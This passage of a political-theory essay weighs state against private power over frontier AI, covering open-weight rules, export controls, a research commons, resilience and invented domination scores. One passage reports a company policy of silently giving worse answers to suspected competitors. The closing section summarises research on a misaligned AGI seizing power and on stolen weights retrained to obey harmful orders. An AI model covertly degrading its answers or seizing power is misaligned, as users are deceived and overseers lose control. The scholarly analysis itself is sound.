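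The European rules also cover downloadable models. Developers who publish a model under an open license are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk," which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. As Tse and colleagues explain, those developers must test their models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, and someone who changes a model enough becomes responsible for the new version. In practice, the rules bind closed developers more tightly. The Commission can order a recall, but that won't remove copies on private machines. A criminal who removes the safeguards won't report himself as the new provider, and a foreign developer with no business in Europe may not pay a fine.

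China has proposed nearly the opposite of the American tests. On October 16, its Commerce Ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its export controls. The draft would restrict the core technology of models trained on "important data" that have at least two trillion parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use these models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft would thus restrict the weights but not hosted access, much as Toh and Jain's Tier 3 would.

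The draft's effect on open releases is hard to predict. According to the state-run Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the draft exempts technology already in the public domain, and the ministry promises automatic licenses for open-source development. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, still saw the draft as a possible change in Beijing's long-standing support for open models.

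Chinese companies must already register such exports, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the duty covers several listed kinds of transfer and any others the ministry later specifies. In republican theory, an official power to extend the list at will is a very clear case of uncontrolled power, and Chinese courts are not independent enough to check it. Users elsewhere would no longer be able to run the strongest Chinese models themselves and would depend on services that Chinese companies run under Chinese law.

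### Whether a ban on open weights could work

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Much depends on whether the ban covers owning, publishing or hosting a model.

A ban on owning the models would fail unless the state searched private computers on a large scale. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that American officials acknowledge they can't realistically remove models that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

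A ban on publishing new frontier models would be much easier to enforce at home, because few companies can train one and all of them have offices and bank accounts. It would have little effect if developers elsewhere kept publishing, so the United States and China would both have to want it. That is less far-fetched than it was. Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that both governments had signaled plans to rein in open weights. He thought the Trump administration's aim in blacklisting Chinese companies was to protect investment in American models. Officials can more easily abuse a safety rule when they also want to shield domestic companies from competition.

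The US government has tried to control exports of model weights before. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that the Commerce Department told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce a Biden-era framework that included such controls. The framework covered closed models but not published weights, so it too restricted only developers who were already keeping their weights private.

Governments could also regulate hosting companies and download sites, because the largest open models won't run on an ordinary computer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work on published models, but only at the right chokepoints. Tse and colleagues similarly expect sites that distribute models to check who their users are. These controls would probably stop many unskilled criminals without home searches. But they would give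 more power to the companies that own the chokepoints. These companies would decide which customers of open models look suspicious, and those that also sell closed models, such as Google, could gain business by turning them away.

Even a ban on hosting would be hard to apply in some cases. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would affect an American company running one on its own servers, one that an American startup has improved, or a model derived from that one and hosted in Europe. Developers routinely merge and retrain models, so officials would need a rule for how much of a banned model another model could contain before it was banned too. Without a clear rule, they could choose whom to prosecute. The Atlantic Council would rather punish fraud and theft, limit some companies' access to chips and let the government decline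 to buy products it distrusts. These measures would be less intrusive than a ban, though punishing misconduct does little to stop attackers whom nobody can identify.

In the United States, a licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Republican political theorists have a separate reason to want these protections, which limit the licensor's power. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must promptly go to court and prove its case, instead of leaving the exhibitor to sue. A similar rule would suit AI because a model loses much of its value within months as better ones appear, so an official could defeat an application by delaying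 it, without giving a reason.

### A research commons

Some critics of concentration would rather build another institution at the frontier than argue over who may download which models. One is Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons and doesn't want openness at all costs, but he objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier and on what.

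Konwinski's example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped it after researchers complained. Konwinski thinks the real problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make. Republican theorists make the same objection to a kindly master.

He wants a research commons with enough computing power, staff and access to the best models to let leading scientists work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He compares it to the internet, which became open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee chose to let anyone build on their protocols.

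The commons would make it easier to check the companies, because its scientists could test a developer's claims without permission and advise legislators who now rely heavily on the companies' own experts. But Konwinski admits that it would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, so its research on dangers might often lag behind their newest models. He also says little about who would govern it. If it built a model too dangerous to publish, its managers would have to decide who could use the model, as a company does now. It might also be reluctant to criticize Nvidia or the White House if it depended on them for money, so it would need several funders, none of whom could close it alone.

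### Protecting the targets

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, society's ability to absorb attacks and recover from them. They argue that governments can't keep AI from spreading, because the knowledge needed to build it is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think trying to stop it would make society more fragile. If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everybody at once, and a society that had counted on keeping dangerous models away would be unprepared when one got out.

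They also doubt that a model can tell good uses from bad ones. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a salesman or a swindler, so they would rather improve the email filters and browsers that protect the swindler's targets. On this view, a government should fund defenses that work whichever model the attacker has.

Defensive measures have an advantage in republican terms. A well-protected clinic doesn't have to rely on an extortionist's fear of prison, so it is safer even from someone the police will never find. And nobody has to decide who may use AI. The state would still have to coerce some people, for instance by requiring clinics to install updates or, as Tse and colleagues mention, requiring DNA manufacturers to check their customers' orders. But these duties fall on a limited number of businesses, which can challenge them in court.

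Resilience takes time to build, however, and tends to reach the rich first. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked because a fix existed but users didn't have it yet. If governments protect large hospitals and neglect small clinics, the clinics' patients will be in the same position as Gädeke's neglected neighborhood, and an open release will make things worse for them.

Restriction can give defenders the time they need. Domination is greater when power lasts longer, so a republican should prefer a restriction that ends on a fixed date. A regulator who can hold back a model for ninety days, while software companies repair the flaws it finds, has far less power than one who can hold it back for as long as he likes. A fixed delay would not be enough for a model that could really help someone start a pandemic, because no government could vaccinate its population against a new disease in ninety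 days.

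## How to weigh state power against private power

A regulator who can delay a model's release for ninety days gains some power over developers and takes some away from extortionists. Judging whether that is a good exchange requires a way to compare the two. Republican theorists have written much more about what domination is than about how to choose between two arrangements that both involve it. Anyone using their theory to decide who should hold the strongest AI therefore has to add a rule for choosing. At least three such rules exist, and they can lead to opposite conclusions in the same case.

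### Three rules for choosing

The total rule is to choose the arrangement with the least domination overall. The political theorist Frank Lovett defends a version of it in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). He argues that a society is just to the extent that its basic institutions minimize the total domination its members can expect to suffer, counting each member equally. Pettit leaned the same way in his 1997 book, where he treated non-domination as a goal for the state to promote. A state could therefore accept a little domination in one place to prevent more in another.

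The total rule has the advantage of counting victims of criminals and victims of officials alike. It also fits Schmidt's case for reducing dangerous power, since giving everyone the same weapon makes people equal but leaves a lot of dangerous power in total. The main objection is that the rule lets many small improvements outweigh one person's subjection to a terrible master. Pettit now asks that every citizen have adequate and equal security, and quotes Cicero's remark that liberty which "isn't equal throughout" isn't liberty at all. But that standard doesn't rank arrangements that all fail it.

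The worst-master rule is to minimize the power of the most powerful master anyone has. No leading republican theorist defends it under that name, but John Locke came close in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He thought a man was much worse off under the arbitrary power of one person who commands 100,000 others than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate people. Similarly, Pettit notes that older republicans worried about all-powerful monarchs more often than about private masters.

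The reason for this rule is that one strong master can take away all your liberties at once, including your means of complaining or leaving, whereas you can often avoid a weak one or get help against him. But the rule ignores how many people dominate you, so someone with a hundred bullies counts as no worse off than someone with one. It also makes any state hard to justify, because a state that can restrain the local bully is stronger than he is. Locke could support government only because he expected it to be far more tightly bound by law than a despot is.

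The take-back rule is to prefer whichever power, state or private, the people subject to it can still take back. The Roman republic followed something like this rule when it limited consuls to one year in office and dictators to six months. Among current theorists, Pettit comes closest to it when he requires that citizens' influence not depend on the government's permission.

Pettit's 2026 paper also suggests how strictly to read "can." Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer, argued that a despot's subjects could free themselves simply by ceasing to pay and obey him. Pettit replies that they can't do this together unless there is a plan that each can follow, expecting the others to do the same. On this reading, people can take back a power only if they already have a way to do it, such as a scheduled election or a law that expires unless legislators renew it.

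This rule suits a technology whose effects nobody can predict well, because people can correct a mistake once they see it. But a ruler can do terrible things before the next election, and nobody can undo a pandemic. It is also unclear who must be able to take the power back. If an agency harasses only a minority and only the majority can dismiss it, the minority is still at its mercy.

### A worked example

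The following numbers are invented only to show how the rules work. Suppose there are ten basic liberties and many people hold strong AI. One resident faces five strangers, each of whom can interfere with two of her liberties. Police, software updates and other checks leave 40 percent of that power unchecked. Her score is 5 × 2 × 0.4 = 4.

Suppose a single agency holds the models and the strangers have none. The agency can interfere with eight of her liberties, and courts, elections and auditors check a share c of its power. Her score is 8 × (1 − c).

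Under the total rule, the agency is better when 8 × (1 − c) is below 4, so c must be above 0.5. Under the worst-master rule, we compare the agency with a single stranger, who scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the agency is better only when c is above 0.9. Between those values, the agency is better under the total rule but worse under the worst-master rule. If c is 0.75, for example, the agency scores 2, which is less than the strangers' combined score of 4 but more than the 0.8 that each scores alone.

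The number of strangers matters a great deal to one rule and not at all to the other.

| Strangers who can reach her | Their combined score | Total rule favors the agency when | Worst-master rule favors the agency when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | c is above 0.9 | c is above 0.9 |
| 5 | 4 | c is above 0.5 | c is above 0.9 |
| 10 | 8 | c is above 0 | c is above 0.9 |
| 20 | 16 | always | c is above 0.9 |

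With twenty strangers, the total rule favors even an unchecked agency. An advocate of centralizing AI can therefore win the argument under this rule by counting every download as another stranger with power over her, although most people who download a model gain no such power.

Better defenses make the agency harder to justify under both rules. If clinics, banks and browser makers raised the checked share of the strangers' power from 60 to 90 percent, the five strangers would score 1 together and 0.2 each. Justifying the agency would then require a c above 0.875 under the total rule and above 0.975 under the worst-master rule.

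Now suppose a model leaks to one stranger despite the agency. Under the total rule, the agency then needs c above 0.6 to be the better option. Under the worst-master rule, it can at best tie, because the resident still faces a stranger who scores 0.8, as her worst master did without the agency.

The take-back rule uses none of these numbers. It favors the agency if its authority expires after two years and only an elected legislature can renew it, even if c is fairly low in the meantime. If the agency could extend its own authority, the rule would not favor it over the strangers, because nobody could take back either the agency's authority or a published model.

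### What the scores leave out

The example compares the strangers with an agency but ignores the government the resident would already have while the strangers held the models. Suppose she lives under a state that can reach eight of her liberties, with checks on 80 percent of its power. It scores 1.6, so it is her worst master even when strangers have powerful AI. If this state takes over the models and can still reach eight liberties, the worst-master rule favors the change only if the checks end up covering more than 80 percent of its power, so citizens would need more control over the state than they had before it acquired the strongest AI. The total rule would favor the change as long as c, the share of the state's power under checks, stayed above 0.3, because removing the strangers' 4 points would make up for a large loss of control over the government.

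An average can also hide whom the agency treats badly. Suppose the checks cover 95 percent of its power over nine-tenths of the population but only 30 percent of its power over the other tenth. The agency's average score is 0.92, far below the strangers' 4, but its score for each member of the minority is 5.6, so they would be better off with the strangers.

Pettit's account of state power helps explain how this happens. He distinguishes a state's corralling power to keep people within its borders, its discriminatory power to treat like cases differently, and its discretionary power to impose whatever uniform laws it likes. Each needs different checks. A constitutional right to leave restrains corralling power, and general, stable laws and independent judges restrain discriminatory power. Elections and the freedom to challenge decisions restrain discretionary power. A single number for c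 doesn't show which of these checks is missing. An agency that decides case by case who may use a frontier model has mostly discriminatory power, so an election that replaces its director every four years may do little for the applicants the agency rejects.

The scores also treat all liberties as equally important and assume that no stranger can reach more than two. Someone with a pathogen that could start a pandemic might reach all ten. If checks covered 60 percent of his power, he would score 4 by himself, and the worst-master rule would favor the agency whenever c was above 0.5. So the rule doesn't always support spreading AI, though Locke's remark might suggest that it does.

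Probability is harder to include. Suppose the five strangers don't have a model yet, and each has a one-in-five chance of getting one and learning how to use it against her. Lovett counts expected domination, so the strangers would score 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the agency would need c above 0.9 even under the total rule. Pettit would say that they don't dominate her yet and that the danger they pose is a separate concern. Either way, a forecast of what the strangers will be able to do can change the answer as much as the choice of rule.

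### The anarchist objection

All these comparisons treat state power and private power as alternatives, so that more of one can mean less of the other. Ruth Kinna and Alex Prichard reject this on republican grounds in *Anarchism and non-domination* (2019). They return to nineteenth-century anarchists who described property in the republican language of slaves and masters. Pierre-Joseph Proudhon argued that emancipation freed the slave but left the land with the master, so the freed man, who had nothing to work with, had to pay the master to use it. Leo Tolstoy imagined an owner who can order his slave John to clean out a cesspool. After abolition the owner can no longer order John to do it, but he has money and can choose which of hundreds of Johns gets the job.

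Labor republicans made similar arguments, but Gourevitch concludes that workers should use the state to redistribute ownership and control. The anarchists thought this would fail because exclusive ownership depends on the state, whose laws, police and ultimately army keep everyone else off the land. Mikhail Bakunin warned that workers who took over the state would become a new ruling class. Kinna and Prichard conclude that anyone who takes non-domination seriously must at least question both the state and private property.

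AI companies rely on the state to enforce their contracts, protect their data centers, and punish employees who leave with a model's weights. A government that regulates these companies therefore also maintains much of the power it is trying to restrain. If it took over their models instead, Bakunin would expect the officials in charge to become the new masters.

Pettit has replied to this kind of argument that, without a state, wealth and power tend to accumulate in fewer and fewer hands, and social norms are very unlikely to prevent it. Kinna and Prichard answer that this happens only under the kind of property that states enforce. Their answer is more convincing for land than for AI. A landowner needs the law to keep others off his fields, but a developer can keep its weights secret, and one with strong enough AI might eventually guard its own buildings. Abolishing the state to end the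 developer's legal title could leave its power intact and remove the only body able to restrain it.

Pettit has also compared living under a state to living under gravity, because everyone has to live under some state. Kinna and Prichard object that states result from political decisions, which people could make differently. They are right that the comparison makes states seem too natural. But a country that dissolved its government would still have neighbors with armies and AI laboratories.

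They don't want lawlessness. Proudhon wanted a constitution without a sovereign state, and he thought people should hold things only while they use them, on terms that groups negotiate democratically. In the worked example, the checks on the strangers came partly from police and courts. Without these or a replacement, the strangers could score as high as 5 × 2 = 10, more than the 8 of a completely unchecked agency. If voluntary federations could check the strangers equally well, the score would stay at 4 and people would have no agency to fear. Kinna and Prichard leave the design of such institutions open, and it is hard to see how a federation of neighbors would stop an extortionist on another continent.

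### Welcoming the state or putting up with it

In his 2012 book, Pettit argues that people should welcome the state as well as accept that they need it, calling it the source of "a great and otherwise unavailable good." He imagines a society without a state in which everyone is morally good. Nobody interferes with the poor, and the rich make sure the poor have what they need, but the poor still depend on the rich remaining good. A state that enforces their rights would end this dependence. Pettit's argument implies that even morally good people need a state to be free, contrary to James Madison's claim that if men were angels, no government would be necessary.

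Daniel Guillery disputes this in *Domination and Enforcement*. The state is itself an agent with more power than any individual, so it helps only if citizens control it. Constitutional safeguards make it unlikely that a state will decide to persecute somebody, but the goodness of the people in Pettit's imaginary society already made interference unlikely. Citizens can also resist their government, but only if many of them act together, and good people without a state could also act together against a powerful wrongdoer. In both societies, a person's protection depends on other people's willingness to help.

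Guillery concludes that states are useful only because of unfortunate facts, such as scarcity and human selfishness. He thinks we should regard state enforcement "with some ambivalence" and look for ways to achieve social goals without it, but he doesn't want to abolish states.

Pettit's 2026 paper suggests a reply. He compares citizens who check their government to drivers who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road. The drivers act together because they share a plan, but they share no plan for attacking cyclists. Citizens likewise share plans for voting, suing and protesting, but none for jointly abandoning these checks. If so, a citizen's security doesn't depend on a group that could simply decide to withdraw it, whereas in the society of good people the rich could decide to withdraw the security of the poor.

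Guillery gives two answers, and both have some force. He argues that people without a state could prepare plans for resistance too. He also doubts that citizens would use their plans only for good purposes. If most people came to believe that good government allowed the persecution of a minority, they could use the same networks and habits of protest to demand that persecution.

Still, a stateless society with agreed rules and standing plans for resisting powerful wrongdoers would have much of what a state has. It would mainly lack a single body with the exclusive right to enforce its decisions, which is how Guillery defines a state. Pettit's argument doesn't show that even good people would need such a body.

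Guillery accepts that facts about how people actually behave, such as the fact that some commit extortion, may justify the state. He can therefore support laws against computer crime, but he would count a new enforcement power as a drawback even if nobody had abused it. Repairing a clinic's software or keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data reduces private domination with little coercion, so on his view a government should prefer these measures where they work. Private domination can justify more state power, but only for the part of the problem that these measures leave unsolved.

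### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

The scores also depend on the assumption that whoever holds the strongest models can control them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines what happens if this assumption fails for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every intellectual task. In the paper's narrow sense, an AGI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI might seize power for its own ends, whereas an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever directs it, such as a criminal, a company's managers or a government.

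Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that we must face either AI that seizes power or people who misuse AI. An AGI that served the interests of everyone who matters morally would not harm some of them on behalf of others. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable for a plotter to use. They distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match its holders' current goals, from dynamic alignment, where the system follows those goals as they change. A statically aligned system would be less useful for a long conspiracy, but its goals could come to differ from those of the people it was meant to serve.

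In practice, though, they think the trade-off is probably real, because many of the methods that align a model also make it easier to direct. A developer trains a model to follow instructions, and someone who has its weights can use similar training to make it follow harmful ones.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that trying to solve this by building an AGI that refuses to help with anything wicked conflicts with another aim of safety research, building systems that people can correct. People who can correct a system can also redirect it to bad ends. For a republican, a system that nobody could correct would be another kindly master, and one that only its owner could correct would leave everyone else dependent on the owner.

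The trade-off matters when deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them gives more people a chance to misuse the model. Withholding them deprives independent researchers of models they could use to study safety, and it concentrates power, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse. "Misuse" therefore includes harm done by the few who control a model as well as by criminals who download one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect these two dangers to trade off against each other in some realistic situations, but don't say which would be worse.

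How to weigh state power against private power depends on facts that vary between models and countries. We need to know who could get the model and what laboratories, money or computers they already have, since a dangerous answer from the model is of little use to someone who can't act on it. We also need to know how closely anyone watches and restrains the users, and whether withholding the weights would stop criminals from getting them. The motives and accountability of the few people who kept the model matter just as much.

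Researchers can test some of this before a release, although the 2025 laboratory trial showed that even a large study can give uncertain results. There is much less evidence on whether citizens could still check a government or company that had gained sole control of the strongest systems. The share c in the worked example stands for this, and nobody can measure it until someone has that control.

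Some measures reduce both dangers, so governments can adopt them before settling the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest outside risk assessments before deployment, clear liability for harm, and rules that make providers check who their customers are. They also want to reduce racing between developers. Governments could do this through an agreement that slows several developers down but keeps them separate. Merging the developers into one project would also stop them racing one another, but it would create the single master that Locke feared.
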